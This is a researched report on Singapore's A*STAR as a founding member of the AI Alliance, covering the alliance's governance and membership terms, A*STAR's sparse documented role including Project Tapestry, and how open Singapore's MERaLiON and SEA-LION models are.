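# A*STAR's membership in the AI Alliance

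## A*STAR, the AI Alliance and the launch of December 2023

The AI Alliance is a coalition of companies, universities and public bodies that promotes open artificial intelligence. IBM and Meta launched it on 5 December 2023, and Singapore's Agency for Science, Technology and Research (A*STAR) joined the same day. A*STAR is the country's lead public-sector research and development agency, working in fields from biomedicine to the physical sciences and engineering. It took part in the alliance through its Institute for Infocomm Research (I2R), which worked on AI and digital technology until a merger in 2026.

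Two other Singaporean bodies are easy to confuse with these. AI Singapore, a national AI programme hosted by the National University of Singapore, is separate from A*STAR. The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) is the government body that supports Singapore's national language models. Neither joined the alliance at its launch.

Much of the alliance's work concerns foundation models, which are large AI models trained on broad data and adapted by others to many uses. Training sets a model's parameters, or weights, which are the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. If the developer lets anyone download the weights, the model is open-weight, whether or not the developer also publishes the data and the training code. People who have the weights can run the model on their own machines and train it further. However, the AI Alliance observed in April 2026 that decisions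 about training data, objectives and architecture typically stay with the institution that built the model.

### The launch

The AI Alliance's launch announcement cited over 50 founding members and collaborators. The accompanying list has 57 entries, counting IBM and Meta. It includes chip makers (AMD, Intel, Cerebras), developers of open models such as Stability AI, many universities, and public science bodies including NASA, CERN and the US National Science Foundation. A*STAR comes first alphabetically and is the only entry from Singapore. Some of the largest AI developers did not join, including Google and Microsoft, whose absence ITPro noted in the headline *Meta and IBM launch new AI alliance, but where's Google and Microsoft?*

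Openness was the point of the exercise. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, said in the announcement that "it's better when AI is developed openly", and the head of one smaller member, the insurance technology company Roadzen, contrasted the alliance with AI under the tight control of a few organisations. The founders set six objectives:

1. Develop benchmarks, evaluation standards and tools for responsible AI, including a catalogue of vetted safety, security and trust tools, and encourage developers to use them.
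2. Advance open foundation models, among them multilingual models, scientific models and multimodal models (those that handle images or speech as well as text).
3. Widen the choice of AI chips by improving the software that those chips need.
4. Support AI skills and exploratory research, with academics and students contributing to the alliance's models and tools.
5. Produce educational material for the public and policymakers on AI's benefits and risks and on "precision regulation", IBM's phrase for rules aimed at particular uses of AI.
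6. Start initiatives and hold events that encourage safe, open development.

None of these had a budget, a deadline or a member assigned to it. According to Datanami's *The IBM Meta AI Alliance Promotes Safe and Open AI Progress* (2023), the alliance was to begin by forming working groups of members across its subject areas, and to establish a governing board and a technical oversight committee to advance the projects and set common standards. None of these bodies existed yet on 5 December. An organisation that joined that day was endorsing a programme and signalling that it might help to carry it out.

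The second objective came closest to I2R's own work. In June 2026, The Edge Singapore credited the institute with developing MERaLiON, a multimodal model that is part of Singapore's effort to build AI that better understands Southeast Asia. The first objective, on evaluation tools, also fits I2R well, though the only evidence in the launch documents is the institute's stated interest in trustworthy AI for practical use, which is hard to pursue without some way of testing models. The third objective was more obviously suited to the chip makers. The fourth suits A*STAR as a whole, since training scientists is part of the agency's job.

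Matching interests are not a commitment, and I2R's statement made no offer as specific as one from another member, the Indian Institute of Technology Bombay. Varsha Apte, who headed its computer science department, said in the launch announcement that the department hoped to help create speech and language models for more languages, accents and dialects. I2R could plausibly have offered the same.

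### I2R's announcement

I2R published its own short notice on A*STAR's website, presenting the institute as a founding member. The notice lists eight aims where the alliance's text lists six, mainly because it splits the first objective into three. In I2R's version, the benchmarks and evaluation standards are for "open model releases" and for putting models into applications. The aim on foundation models is shorter and omits multilingual models, the part most relevant to I2R. Not much can be concluded from these differences, because the longer list may be an earlier draft that the founders had sent to members.

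The notice and the alliance's announcement carry the same statement by Sun Sumei, then I2R's acting executive director. Sun described I2R as an institute that tries to make its research useful to "the national needs of Singapore and its people". Sun said membership would let I2R play "a pivotal role in the ecosystem" and contribute to "ethical and trustworthy AI innovations with well-regulated AI models". The statement does not mention any models, datasets, staff or money that I2R would provide.

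Sun's statement also does not contain the word "open", which is a little surprising in a welcome to an alliance for open AI. But the omission is weak evidence that I2R had reservations about open models. The representatives of the Cleveland Clinic, Imperial College London, Keio University and the Technical University of Munich did not use the word either, and I2R's notice, a few lines above Sun's statement, describes the alliance's purpose as AI that is "open, innovative and responsible".

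"Well-regulated" is the more distinctive choice, since of the members quoted in the launch announcement, only Sun mentioned regulation. Sun did not explain the phrase, which could mean models subject to law or just models that their developers properly control. It would be natural for a government research institute to want either, and both are compatible with releasing a model's weights.

The sources also differ on who joined. The alliance's list gives the member as "Agency for Science, Technology and Research (A*STAR)", while Sun, speaking for I2R, called the institute itself a founding member. Similarly, the list includes the Indian Institute of Technology Bombay, but Apte spoke for its computer science department. Most likely, A*STAR was the formal member and I2R did any work that membership involved. Neither announcement quotes anyone from A*STAR's central leadership or mentions any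 other A*STAR institute.

### Who has led the alliance since

IBM and Meta initially led the alliance together. Anthony Annunziata, IBM's director of AI open innovation, led the alliance's creation with Meta, according to his AI Conference speaker profile, *Anthony Annunziata*.

The coalition that A*STAR joined was not incorporated until about a year and a half later. On 20 June 2025 the AI Alliance (2025), which by then had more than 180 member organisations, announced that it had incorporated as two non-profits under the US tax code. A 501(c)(3), the form used by charities and educational and scientific bodies, was to run research and open-source projects. A 501(c)(6), the form used by trade associations, was to handle policy advocacy and industry standards. Annunziata and a representative of Meta, whom the announcement did not name, were to co-chair both boards. The other seats on the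 research board went to people from BrightQuery, Common Crawl, MLCommons and ETH Zurich, and those on the advocacy board went to people from Aitomatic and ServiceNow. A steering committee with representatives of 20 member organisations continued to oversee the projects, roughly the role the founders had intended for a technical oversight committee.

Meta's role then faded, and for some months in 2026 only one founding company led the alliance. On 2 April 2026 the AI Alliance's *Leadership* page still listed a Meta seat on each board, with "To be announced" in place of a name. By 13 June the alliance had removed the Meta seats from its list of directors, leaving Annunziata on both boards. In mid-August the page listed Annunziata as chairman of the research body, now called the AI Alliance Community, and as the only board member of the trade association.

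By 29 November Annunziata's name had gone too. The AI Alliance's *Leadership* page of that date lists no one from IBM or Meta on the Community's board and gives no names for the trade association's board. The Community's section lists Christopher Nguyen of Aitomatic, Rebecca Weiss of MLCommons, Greg Lindahl of Common Crawl and Jose Plehn of BrightQuery, together with Yann LeCun, the alliance's chief science advisor. LeCun, a Turing Award winner, spent years at Meta but had already left to co-found a start-up, AMI Labs, when the alliance announced the appointment in April 2026.

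The page gives no reason for Annunziata's disappearance, and the lack of any names on the association board looks more like a gap between appointments than a settled arrangement. IBM is still involved. The alliance's lead for Europe, Agata Ferretti, works from IBM's research laboratory in Zurich. Alliance gatherings took place at IBM's New York office in mid-2026, which the AI Alliance's *The Week AI Sovereignty Became an Engineering Discipline* describes, and on 7 October. In November the AI Alliance's blog featured a design for a national AI system that IBM had published with two Indian partners, BharatGen and NxtGen. There is much less evidence of Meta's involvement. Neither company is in the consortium that the alliance lists for its main 2026 venture, a shared-training effort called *Project Tapestry*.

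"IBM- and Meta-led" is therefore a fair description of the alliance at its launch and, at least formally, of the structure announced in June 2025, but it is out of date for 2026. IBM alone held the chair until at least mid-August, and by the end of November it was an active participant with no listed seat on either board.

No one from A*STAR or I2R appears on any of the board lists between June 2025 and November 2026. The June 2025 announcement said that both boards expected to grow to represent "global and organizational diversity", yet the directors listed in November 2026 include nobody from an Asian institution. A*STAR could still have been active at a lower level, since most members of a coalition this size will never have a board seat, but its founding membership brought it no visible share in running the alliance.

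The 2025 announcement described the research body as a registered 501(c)(3). On 30 November 2026, a notice at the foot of the alliance's website stated that the Community's application for recognition under that section was still pending with the US tax authority. Forming a non-profit company and obtaining tax-exempt status are separate steps, which the announcement may have conflated. Donors therefore cannot yet be sure that their gifts are tax-deductible. In August 2026 the AI Alliance described the trade association, which has fee-paying members, as a means of raising money for open-source projects and paying for non-profit AI work. Neither the research body nor the trade association existed when A*STAR joined the alliance.

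### What became of I2R

I2R no longer exists under that name. In a speech on 9 December 2025, A*STAR's chairman, Tan Chorh Chuan, announced that the agency would merge it with its Institute of High Performance Computing. Tan (2025), in *Strengthening Singapore’s Scientific Foundations for the Next Decade*, said the aim was to bring data, AI and computing power "under one roof" so that A*STAR could take on larger problems. The merger was part of a bigger push by Singapore, which had just announced a five-year research budget of 37 billion Singapore dollars, up 32% on the previous one, with AI, data and computing among its three main areas.

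The merged body, the A*STAR Institute of Advanced Intelligence and Computing (A*STAR IAIC), began work on 1 July 2026. Su Yi is its executive director, and A*STAR says its mission is to advance research in data, AI and computing to deliver results for Singapore "at speed and scale". Earlier projects of both institutes continue under the new name, which A*STAR now also uses for past work. A search for I2R's work in the alliance may therefore turn up IAIC, even for work done years before IAIC existed.

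If the member was A*STAR, as the launch list has it, the merger did not affect the membership. If it was I2R, as Sun's statement implied, the new institute, IAIC, is the obvious successor, but A*STAR's press release on the merger covered projects and did not mention outside memberships.

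## What membership requires and what A*STAR is known to have contributed

If A*STAR signed an agreement when it joined the AI Alliance, that agreement is not public. The alliance has published general membership terms, which show what a public research agency takes on by joining. But those terms date from 2025 and 2026, so they may not match what A*STAR agreed to in December 2023, when the alliance had no legal form or working groups.

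There is also little evidence of what A*STAR has done as a member. The clearest is the AI Alliance's *Project Tapestry · Workshop Report* (2026), which lists an I2R researcher, Aw Ai Ti, among the attendees of a planning workshop in May 2026. The alliance's main project pages do not credit A*STAR with any model, dataset or tool.

### Joining, and what a member owes

Only organisations can be members of the AI Alliance. Its members include government and research bodies, so a state agency's membership is not unusual. Individuals can join working groups or contribute code whether or not their employer is a member, so a researcher's name on a project does not prove that their institution is one.

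Organisations can apply only by invitation, according to the AI Alliance's *Join our community* page. The alliance's four criteria for choosing them appear in the AI Alliance's *What are the criteria for an organization to be considered for membership?*:

- Alignment with the alliance's mission, which an applicant demonstrates through open-source contributions, open innovation and open standards. Its executives should already support the application.
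- Commitment of resources to significant projects. These can be money, skilled people, software or computing power.
- Diversity, meaning that the applicant adds a different geographic, organisational or social perspective.
- Influence, meaning that the applicant's activities and reputation help the alliance to lead.

The alliance says that attractive candidates "generally meet" these criteria, so the criteria are closer to a description of a good applicant than to a test. A*STAR would have met the last two easily, since it was the only Singaporean name on the launch list and a country's lead research agency gives a coalition some authority. Commitment is the criterion that involves something concrete, and A*STAR's launch notice named no specific project that I2R planned to support.

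The duty that follows is modest. The AI Alliance expects a non-paying member to contribute resources such as time, talent and assets to at least one working group or project. The wording is looser still in the AI Alliance's *How are member organizations expected to contribute to the Alliance?*, where "supporting the community" can also count. That page lists six focus areas in which members can take part:

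1. Education and training in AI, together with exploratory research
2. Safety and trust
3. Agents, tools and common designs for applications
4. A wider choice of AI hardware
5. Open datasets and open foundation models
6. Policy work and advocacy

Five of the six areas come almost directly from the founders' 2023 objectives, and the one on agents and tools is new. Dean Wampler (2025), the alliance's head of technology, wrote in *Open Trusted Data Initiative (OTDI) Overview* that members could choose one or more areas to work in and move between them as their priorities changed. The alliance has since grouped its projects into three broader categories: open data and models, agents, and safety and governance.

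The alliance expects members to attend regular working-group meetings, but its published terms set no minimum number of staff or hours and list no penalty for a member that does nothing. A research agency could probably meet its obligation by sending one scientist to a fortnightly call, and nobody outside the group would know that this was all it did.

### The free Community and the paying Association

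Since the alliance incorporated in 2025, it has had two kinds of membership. The research body, now called the Community, charges nothing. The trade association charges annual dues and is for commercial organisations. In January 2026 the AI Alliance listed these rates:

| Tier | Annual dues (US$) | Main benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Anchor member (by invitation) | 75,000 | Seat on the programme steering committee, the right to lead or co-lead a working group, four opinion pieces a year |
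| Large company (1,000 or more staff) or major supporter | 50,000 | Access to all working groups, early access to research, two opinion pieces a year |
| Medium company (100–999 staff) or supporter | 15,000 | Access to all working groups, early access to research, one opinion piece a year |
| Small company (1–99 staff) | 1,250 | Access to all working groups, early access to research |

The AI Alliance later replaced these tiers with Platinum, Gold, Silver and Start-up & SMB (small and medium-sized businesses), and did not publish their prices. Platinum members get a seat on a policy steering committee, and Gold members get a vote for it. Silver is for companies with more than 100 people, and Start-up & SMB is for smaller firms and "industry-aligned non-profits". Applications to the association are open, and the AI Alliance automatically makes association members part of the Community, so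 the invitation rule is less strict than it sounds.

The Community best suits a public research agency. None of the association's tiers is designed for a government body, although "major supporter" in the January list might have covered one. The dues also go largely towards influencing policy in the United States. The AI Alliance plans to spend them on a publicity campaign, policy explainers, briefings for Congress and the administration, and a policy framework for AI modelled on one from the early internet. It warns members that the share spent on lobbying is not tax-deductible. It would be odd for a Singaporean state agency to pay for lobbying in Washington, and there is no sign that A*STAR does.

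If A*STAR still belongs to the alliance, it most likely belongs to the Community, and membership requires only staff time. No document confirms this, and the alliance has not explained how it assigned existing members when it split in two.

### The first working groups

The first real opportunity for members to contribute came in February 2024, when the AI Alliance set up two working groups.

The AI Safety and Trust Tooling group was to publish guidance on safety, ethics and cybersecurity, including a showcase of tools. It was also to improve the models and datasets that developers use to detect sensitive data, check model quality and find security threats. Its most ambitious task was to establish a "definitive" set of benchmarks for AI models and applications. The AI Policy Advocacy group was to bring engineers and policymakers together at public events, publish members' views on subjects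 such as regulation and access to hardware, and speak to governments on behalf of people who depend on open-source AI.

Both groups had produced work by the end of the year. According to the AI Alliance's *Our First Year* (2024), the safety group produced a guide to tools for evaluating AI systems, which catalogued work by members such as IBM, Meta and the benchmarking organisation MLCommons. The alliance also released version 0.1 of a software platform for running evaluations, a taxonomy of risks, and a dashboard for comparing safety benchmarks. This is a good deal of work, but the guide and the early platform are still some way short of a definitive set of benchmarks.

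The alliance answered consultations by two US agencies and Japan's competition authority, and it opposed SB 1047, a Californian bill on the safety of large AI models. It described each of these policy positions as "a broad consensus of leaders" in its member organisations. That description does not show that every member endorsed them, so it would be a mistake to read the statement on SB 1047 as A*STAR's opinion, let alone Singapore's.

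I2R's stated interest in trustworthy AI made the safety group the obvious one for it to join. Whether it did is unknown.

### Looking for A*STAR in the record

The weakest evidence that an organisation participates in the alliance is its name on a list of members. Staff attendance at an event is stronger evidence, co-authoring a paper or a piece of software is stronger still, and leading a project is the strongest. A*STAR's known record consists of a listing at the launch in 2023 and attendance at the workshop in 2026. There is no documented case of A*STAR co-authoring or leading anything in the alliance.

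The alliance's review of its first year is the best place to look for more, because it names some of the organisations in its main groups. A*STAR is not among them, but the lists are far from complete:

| Area of work in 2024 | Participants | Organisations taking part | Organisations named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety and trust | More than 230 | Over 40 | 14 |
| Applications and tools | More than 500 | More than 50 | 12 |
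| Open Trusted Data Initiative | More than 150 | More than 20 | 11 |
| Skills and education | More than 150 | More than 25 | 18 |

The AI Alliance did not name roughly two-thirds of the organisations in its safety group, so I2R could have been one of them. The same review names five members that committed to lead a new climate group (Imperial College, MBZUAI, ServiceNow, IBM and NASA), so A*STAR's absence from that list is better evidence that it did not have a leading role.

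Other records have similar gaps. The AI Alliance's *Join This Initiative!* page lists eleven contributing members of the Open Trusted Data Initiative, which catalogues datasets with clear licences and known origins. They include Cornell University, Sony and Salesforce but not A*STAR, though the page says more names will follow. The alliance's *Materials and Chemistry Working Group* page has no full roster, and the released models it describes are IBM's. The group would suit A*STAR's work in the physical sciences, and it holds separate meetings for the Japanese time zone, which is an hour ahead of Singapore.

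A*STAR may also be represented on the steering committee, but the AI Alliance (2025) did not name the committee's 20 organisations, some of them from government, in its incorporation announcement. The team that runs the alliance's programmes includes nobody from A*STAR, and it has a regional lead for Europe but none for Asia.

The alliance has held at least one event in Singapore. A Meetup listing describes an evening with IBM that included a talk on the alliance, a half-hour panel on generative AI and ethics, and a tour of IBM's Innovation Studio. The listing names no speakers, so it is unclear whether anyone from I2R was on the panel.

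The alliance's published material on Aitomatic, a Californian company that builds AI for industry, is quite different. Aitomatic led the development of SemiKong, a language model trained on expert knowledge of semiconductor manufacturing and the first industry-specific model the alliance released. The AI Alliance's *Open Models and Data Projects* page lists the principal developers as Aitomatic, the Japanese equipment maker Tokyo Electron, the Vietnamese firm FPT Software and the alliance itself. The alliance credits members that lead projects of this kind, so it would probably have published something about a large A*STAR project within the alliance.

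A small contribution by A*STAR might not appear in the alliance's published material. Researchers can send code to a project without its home page mentioning their employer, and the alliance seldom mentions most of its more than 200 member organisations. The contributor histories of its code repositories and the author lists of related papers would be better places to look. Without them, the evidence supports only the conclusion that A*STAR has no prominent role in the alliance's published projects. It does not show that A*STAR was inactive, let alone that it withdrew.

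### Project Tapestry

The workshop that Aw attended was about Project Tapestry, which the AI Alliance announced in April 2026. Tapestry is an attempt to let institutions in different countries train a foundation model together without handing over their data. The design works in a cycle:

1. Each participating site receives a copy of a shared base model.
2. The site trains its copy on its own data, using its own machines.
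3. It returns the resulting changes to the model's weights, while the data stays where it is.
4. The project reviews the changes, merges them into the base model and distributes the improved version.

Each participant can also adapt the base model into a version that it owns and controls, for example one suited to its own language and laws. The AI Alliance calls these versions "sovereign derivatives".

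Wampler told the workshop that, besides averaging everyone's numbers to merge them, the project would need to keep a history of contributions, give maintainers the right to review them, and be able to undo a single bad update. Participants also discussed several ways to contribute data. Some data could be open to everyone, some could go to the consortium for training but not for redistribution, and some could stay on local machines or serve only a participant's private version. This flexibility is probably the main attraction for a public agency with data that it cannot legally export.

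However, keeping data local does not guarantee that it stays secret, because changes in a model's weights can reveal information about the training data. The AI Alliance has assigned a provisional work group on security and privacy to analyse this leakage and define technical protections.

The AI Alliance reported the first result on 1 September 2026. Four sites had trained and tuned shared models by exchanging only weights, not training data. Two of the sites were BharatGen, an Indian project building AI models for the country's languages, and Monash University in Australia. The other two were in Sydney and Virginia.

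The test also exposed difficulties. Halving the number of merges while keeping the total amount of training constant made the result about a third worse, so sites cannot communicate less without harming the model. The Indian site, which had more computing power and a better network than the Australian one, finished its data first and merged only a couple of updates from its peer. A small partner might reasonably worry that its data may barely affect a larger partner's final model. However, local training continued when connections dropped, and no site had to wait for another beyond a set limit.

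Further training on culturally grounded material changed how a model answered surveys about values but did not significantly change its behaviour in open-ended use. In June the AI Alliance had reported progress in aligning models with Vietnamese culture. If that progress is measured by surveys, the September finding makes it harder to know whether the models' behaviour in open-ended use has changed too.

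Tapestry is still far from its goal of a frontier model. Its roadmap is to train a small model from scratch by the end of 2026 and attempt a frontier-scale one no earlier than summer 2027, if it has the money, data and computing power.

### Singapore's part in Tapestry

The official attendee list for the Paris workshop of 7–8 May 2026 includes two people from Singaporean institutions, Aw, whose affiliation the AI Alliance gives as "A*STAR I²R", and Jian Gang Ngui of AI Singapore. Aw's attendance is direct evidence that I2R had contact with the alliance almost two and a half years after the launch. Ngui's attendance is not evidence about A*STAR's membership, because AI Singapore is a separate organisation.

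The list is not evidence that Aw and Ngui did much work. It names 46 people who joined "in Paris and online", while the alliance put the gathering at roughly 30, so some people probably attended remotely, and Aw may have been one of them. The report describes the contributions of ten speakers in the main sessions. Neither Aw nor Ngui is among them, though both may have spoken in discussion.

At the end of the workshop, Anthony Annunziata, who then chaired the alliance, asked attendees to identify technical staff who could start work and partners who could help to fund and organise the project. In June the alliance announced that India's BharatGen would co-lead work on distributed training, and described the involvement of Vietnam's National Innovation Center and the technology company FPT. It did not mention a commitment from Singapore in the announcement. In October 2026 a post in the alliance's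 *Blogs* again singled out Vietnam and India for expanded collaboration.

A*STAR and AI Singapore are also missing from the AI Alliance's list of Tapestry consortium members. The members are BharatGen, Monash University, Flower Labs, Aitomatic and Stony Brook University. OpenMined, Common Crawl and the mobile industry body GSMA were to join for the next stage, from September to November 2026. This list is stronger evidence than the partial rosters of 2024 because it is supposed to show who is in the consortium. It suggests that A*STAR's attendance at the workshop had not led it to join by the time of the first result. Someone from A*STAR could still be helping in one of Tapestry's eight provisional work groups, for which the alliance has published no rosters.

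It is unconfirmed whether A*STAR is still formally a member. There is no known announcement of its departure, and Aw's attendance is consistent with continued membership. But the AI Alliance described the attendees as researchers, technical leaders and institutional partners, and did not say their organisations had to be members.

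## What openness means and how far Singapore favours open models

The AI Alliance promotes open AI, but a developer can open some parts of a model and keep others closed. Five parts matter for judging Singapore's models:

- The weights, which an open-weight model makes available by definition.
- The code. Developers often publish the code that runs a model but not the code that trained it.
- The training data, which outsiders need if they want to rebuild the model or check what went into it.
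- The licence, which sets out what people may do with the files they download.
- The evaluation tools, meaning the test material and scoring scripts behind a developer's performance figures.

Developers and officials in Singapore often call a model "open-source" when they have released its weights but only some of the rest.

Singapore has two state-funded families of large language models (LLMs), SEA-LION and MERaLiON. Both belong to the National Multimodal LLM Programme, which A*STAR (2023) announced on 6 December 2023, the day after the alliance's launch. The National Research Foundation provided S$70 million for two years of work, according to IMDA's *National Multimodal LLM Programme*. In its announcement, A*STAR presented I2R mainly as a source of speech expertise for SEA-LION, which AI Singapore had already started. I2R later built its own family, MERaLiON, which specialises in speech.

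The comparison below uses a recent model from each family, A*STAR's *MERaLiON-3-10B* and AI Singapore's *Qwen-SEA-LION-v4.5-27B-IT*. The details come from the model cards, the notes that developers publish with a model. The MERaLiON card is undated, and the SEA-LION card is from May 2026.

| Part | MERaLiON-3-10B | Qwen-SEA-LION-v4.5-27B-IT |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | Google's Gemma 2 9B | Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B |
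| Weights | Free to download | Free to download |
| Code | Sample code for running the model | Sample code for running the model |
| Training data | 150,000 hours of audio, described only in outline | A named instruction dataset; public releases are subsets of the full corpus |
| Licence | MERaLiON Public Licence | MIT License |
| Evaluation | Scores published, new benchmark promised with a later paper | Public leaderboard |

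Both are clearly open-weight models, and neither card includes the code that trained the model.

### MERaLiON

I2R first released MERaLiON in December 2024. A*STAR's *Overview of MERaLiON* offers three downloads, each with a technical report: a model that answers questions about audio, a speech encoder (the component that turns sound into numbers a language model can use) and a text model.

The text model shows what open weights allow. In *MERaLiON-TextLLM*, Huang, Vangani and colleagues (2025) started from the 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3. (The abstract gives the base as Llama 3, but the body gives it as Llama 3.1, a later release.) They trained it on another 125 billion tokens, or word fragments, of English, Chinese and Indonesian, and tried teaching the Llama base to follow instructions with about 3 million examples. The instruction-trained model did worse than Meta's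 own instruction-tuned model, so the team merged the weights of several related models into one. On a general-knowledge test, the merged model scored 71% in Indonesian and 69% in Chinese, against 66% and 63% for Meta's. It did worse than Meta's on logical reasoning in Chinese.

A customer using a closed model over the internet receives only its outputs, so could not have done this. But the results suggest that the choice of base model can matter more than the work done on it afterwards. On questions about China, I2R's model scored 51%, up from 46% for Meta's base model, while Alibaba's Qwen2.5, a model of similar size, scored 80% without any modification by I2R.

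The audio model, described in *MERaLiON-AudioLLM* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2025), combines a speech encoder from OpenAI's Whisper with AI Singapore's SEA-LION v3, which was built on Google's Gemma 2. I2R released the model's weights, the software for serving it, and a cleaned and expanded version of Singapore's national speech corpus. The 260,000 hours of training data also included in-house recordings, so outsiders could not rebuild the model from the public data alone. Aw Ai Ti, the I2R researcher on the attendee list for the alliance's Paris workshop, is an author of both papers, which makes MERaLiON the most likely subject of any exchange between I2R and the alliance.

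I2R used a custom licence, the MERaLiON Public Licence. A*STAR listed its first version on the original audio model's card, and MERaLiON-3-10B carries a licence of the same name. A*STAR's *MERaLiON Public Licence*, as published with a related emotion-recognition model, adds conditions to the MIT License, which permits almost any use, including commercial use. Anyone who shares the model must credit its creators, mark any changes and pass on the terms. Anyone who shares an adapted version must also hold the rights to whatever they added and cover the creators' costs if someone brings a claim over it. That last condition might put off a small company, though the licence is permissive by most standards. The terms may differ for the models that use Gemma 2, because Google attaches its own conditions to anything derived from it.

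The latest generation is MERaLiON-3. A*STAR tested the 10-billion-parameter model against its predecessor and three foreign models on 59 benchmarks, covering tasks such as answering questions about speech and recognising a speaker's age. It came first on 31 of them but had the highest average in only one of the four task groups. This is still a respectable result for a model whose base dates from 2024, since the comparison included Google's Gemini 3 Flash.

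MERaLiON-3 also shows the limits of I2R's openness. A*STAR's *MERaLiON-3-3B-ASR* describes two speech-recognition systems, one that anyone can download and one that A*STAR hosts for customers to use over the internet. The hosted system is more accurate. Its word error rate, roughly the share of words it gets wrong, is 36% for Hokkien, a Chinese dialect spoken in Singapore, compared with 47% for the downloadable model. The gap is only about two percentage points on speech that mixes languages.

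Outsiders can check part of this. A*STAR publishes its scoring scripts, but only one of the 13 datasets in its mixed-language test is public. That dataset supplies about a fifth of the test's hours of speech. The other 12 are proprietary or A*STAR's own.

Keeping the best version as a service makes sense if the aim is to get businesses to use MERaLiON. In November 2026 the Singaporean bank UOB announced that it would deploy a system based on the model to help its relationship managers in five countries understand customers (Cher, 2026, *UOB to deploy A*Star AI model Meralion for customer interactions*). The article does not specify whether UOB will use open weights or a hosted service.

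### SEA-LION

AI Singapore has gone further. It released two version 3 SEA-LION models, one built from Meta's Llama 3.1 and the other from Google's Gemma 2, under the MIT License so that everyone could use them "without restrictions" (Ng, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025, *SEA-LION*). That is doubtful, since Meta and Google both impose conditions on models derived from theirs, and AI Singapore cannot waive them.

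The paper describes its data in much more detail than I2R's model cards do. It gives the mix of the 200 billion tokens used for further training (55% Southeast Asian languages, 25% English and 20% computer code) and lists the main sources, many of them public collections such as Common Crawl and Wikipedia. Another laboratory could use this information to assemble a similar dataset, though not an identical one.

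The team chose Gemma because it did best on multilingual tests. On SEA-HELM, a set of tests for Southeast Asian languages, Google's instruction-tuned Gemma 2 averaged 55 and Meta's Llama 3.1 averaged 41. AI Singapore's training raised Gemma's score to 69 and Llama's to 62. When the team picked models to merge, it considered how open their licences were as well as how they performed.

Later versions of SEA-LION moved away from Llama. TechNode's *Singapore's national AI program drops Meta model and switches to Alibaba's Qwen* (November 2025) reported that AI Singapore had adopted Qwen3-32B for a new version, and Alibaba Cloud's *Alibaba Qwen powers AI Singapore latest LLM* confirms this. Alibaba added 100 billion tokens of Southeast Asian text, while AI Singapore supplied regional datasets and ran the evaluation.

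AI Singapore replaced Meta's models with Alibaba's but kept Google's, so the change was less complete than the headline suggests. Google DeepMind's *AI Singapore* describes another SEA-LION release that uses Gemma 3. When version 4.5 came out on 20 May 2026, Montalan (2026), a member of the SEA-LION team, listed both Qwen 3.6 and Gemma 4 as base models.

The Qwen version depends fairly heavily on Alibaba. AI Singapore trained it by distillation, in which a smaller model learns to imitate a larger model's outputs, and the larger model was also a Qwen model, with 397 billion parameters. Alibaba cannot take back the weights AI Singapore has already downloaded, but it could decide not to release the next ones.

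### Does Singapore favour open models?

The evidence that Singapore favours open models is the state's funding, its use of other countries' open weights, its testing tools and what ministers have said.

Public money paid for both model families, and their developers have repeatedly released weights. However, the programme's stated goals are to train AI talent, build an industry and establish a trusted environment for AI, and they do not include open release. Josephine Teo, the minister for digital development and information, gave a more practical reason for openness. In *Opening Address by Minister Josephine Teo at ATxSummit 2025*, Teo (2025) said that regional partners had contributed datasets and that "in turn, SEA-LION has been kept open-source". Partners in other countries would presumably have been less willing to share data for a closed Singaporean product. Similarly, AI Singapore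 and Google promised to release the datasets from Project SEALD, their joint effort to collect better training material in the region's languages.

Singapore also builds on foreign open weights, but this is weaker evidence that it favours openness, because a small country has good reasons to use them whatever it thinks of openness. I2R could train MERaLiON-3-10B in about two and a half days on 128 chips only because Google had already done the expensive training. In a parliamentary exchange that appears in the Leader of the Opposition's *Developing Indigenous Capabilities for Artificial Intelligence Solutions* (2023), the government argued that Singapore need not rely solely on home-grown AI, citing the country's aviation industry, which thrives without owning aircraft technology.

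Singapore also does not use every available open model. In July 2025 Teo told Fortune (2025) that the country was not using DeepSeek, a Chinese open-weight model, in its own AI development. AI Singapore adopted Qwen, which is also Chinese, four months later, so the objection was probably not to Chinese models in general.

The testing tools are open too. Singapore launched AI Verify, a framework and toolkit for checking whether companies use AI responsibly, in 2022 and made it open-source in 2023, according to Tech Wire Asia's *Singapore's AI strategy 2.0 explained*. Smart Nation Singapore's *National AI Strategy* page also lists Project Moonshot, an open-source toolkit that benchmarks language models and probes them for harmful behaviour. This is solid evidence that Singapore favours open tools for governance, but it shows little about which models Singapore prefers, since the tools can also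 test closed models.

The warmest official statement on open models came in October 2024. In *Minister Josephine Teo's comments at Meta APAC AI Accelerator Finals 2024*, Teo (2024) said that "open source becomes important" because developers without a large company's resources need something to build on. She credited open models, including Llama 3, with much of the growth in Singapore's AI industry. But she was speaking at a Meta event, where praise for Llama was to be expected, and in the same conversation she said Singapore had no "not invented here" approach and did not mind where an innovation came from.

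The formal documents show less enthusiasm for open models. None of the ten priorities in the Singapore Government's *NAIS update*, the revised National AI Strategy of May 2026, mentions them. The closest is the aim of making Singapore a "trusted hub for open exchange and substantive partnerships", which also appears in the ministry's factsheet, MDDI's *Update to Singapore's National AI Strategy*. "Open exchange" is a vague phrase and may not refer to open models.

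Two months later, MDDI (2026) answered an MP's question in parliament about how Singapore would keep its access to frontier AI after a US order barred foreigners from two of Anthropic's models. It said Singapore would maintain access to a range of models "through partnerships with multiple providers" and would keep advocating "an AI ecosystem that is open". Here "open" seems to mean that countries can choose among suppliers, including suppliers of closed models.

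The government does have a practical reason to choose open models for work with sensitive data. In January 2024 it told parliament that agencies could fine-tune open-source models for such work but had to run them on government machines. The reply, MDDI's *MCI's response to PQ on Regulations on Input Prompts*, was about confidentiality, but agencies can follow the rule only with models they can install on their own servers, which rules out most closed ones.

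Singapore also works readily with suppliers of closed models. A*STAR signed a memorandum with Microsoft in March 2025 on integrating MERaLiON into Microsoft 365 and Copilot, according to MLex's *Singapore launches enhanced multimodal LLM designed for Southeast Asia* (2025). Microsoft also belongs to the consortium of companies and public bodies that I2R set up to find uses for the model. MERaLiON remains just as open, since anyone can still download it, but these arrangements suggest that I2R is willing to let it be used in a closed product.

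The government is also a customer, and it developed its public-services chatbot with OpenAI. In 2025 Josephine Teo said that about a third of public officers were using a "secure, in-house version of ChatGPT" each month, according to GovInsider's *Singapore launches upgraded version of Southeast Asia's LLM MERaLiON*. The title of EDB's *Singapore updates National AI Strategy, partners Google and OpenAI* indicates that the strategy update coincided with new partnerships with both companies.

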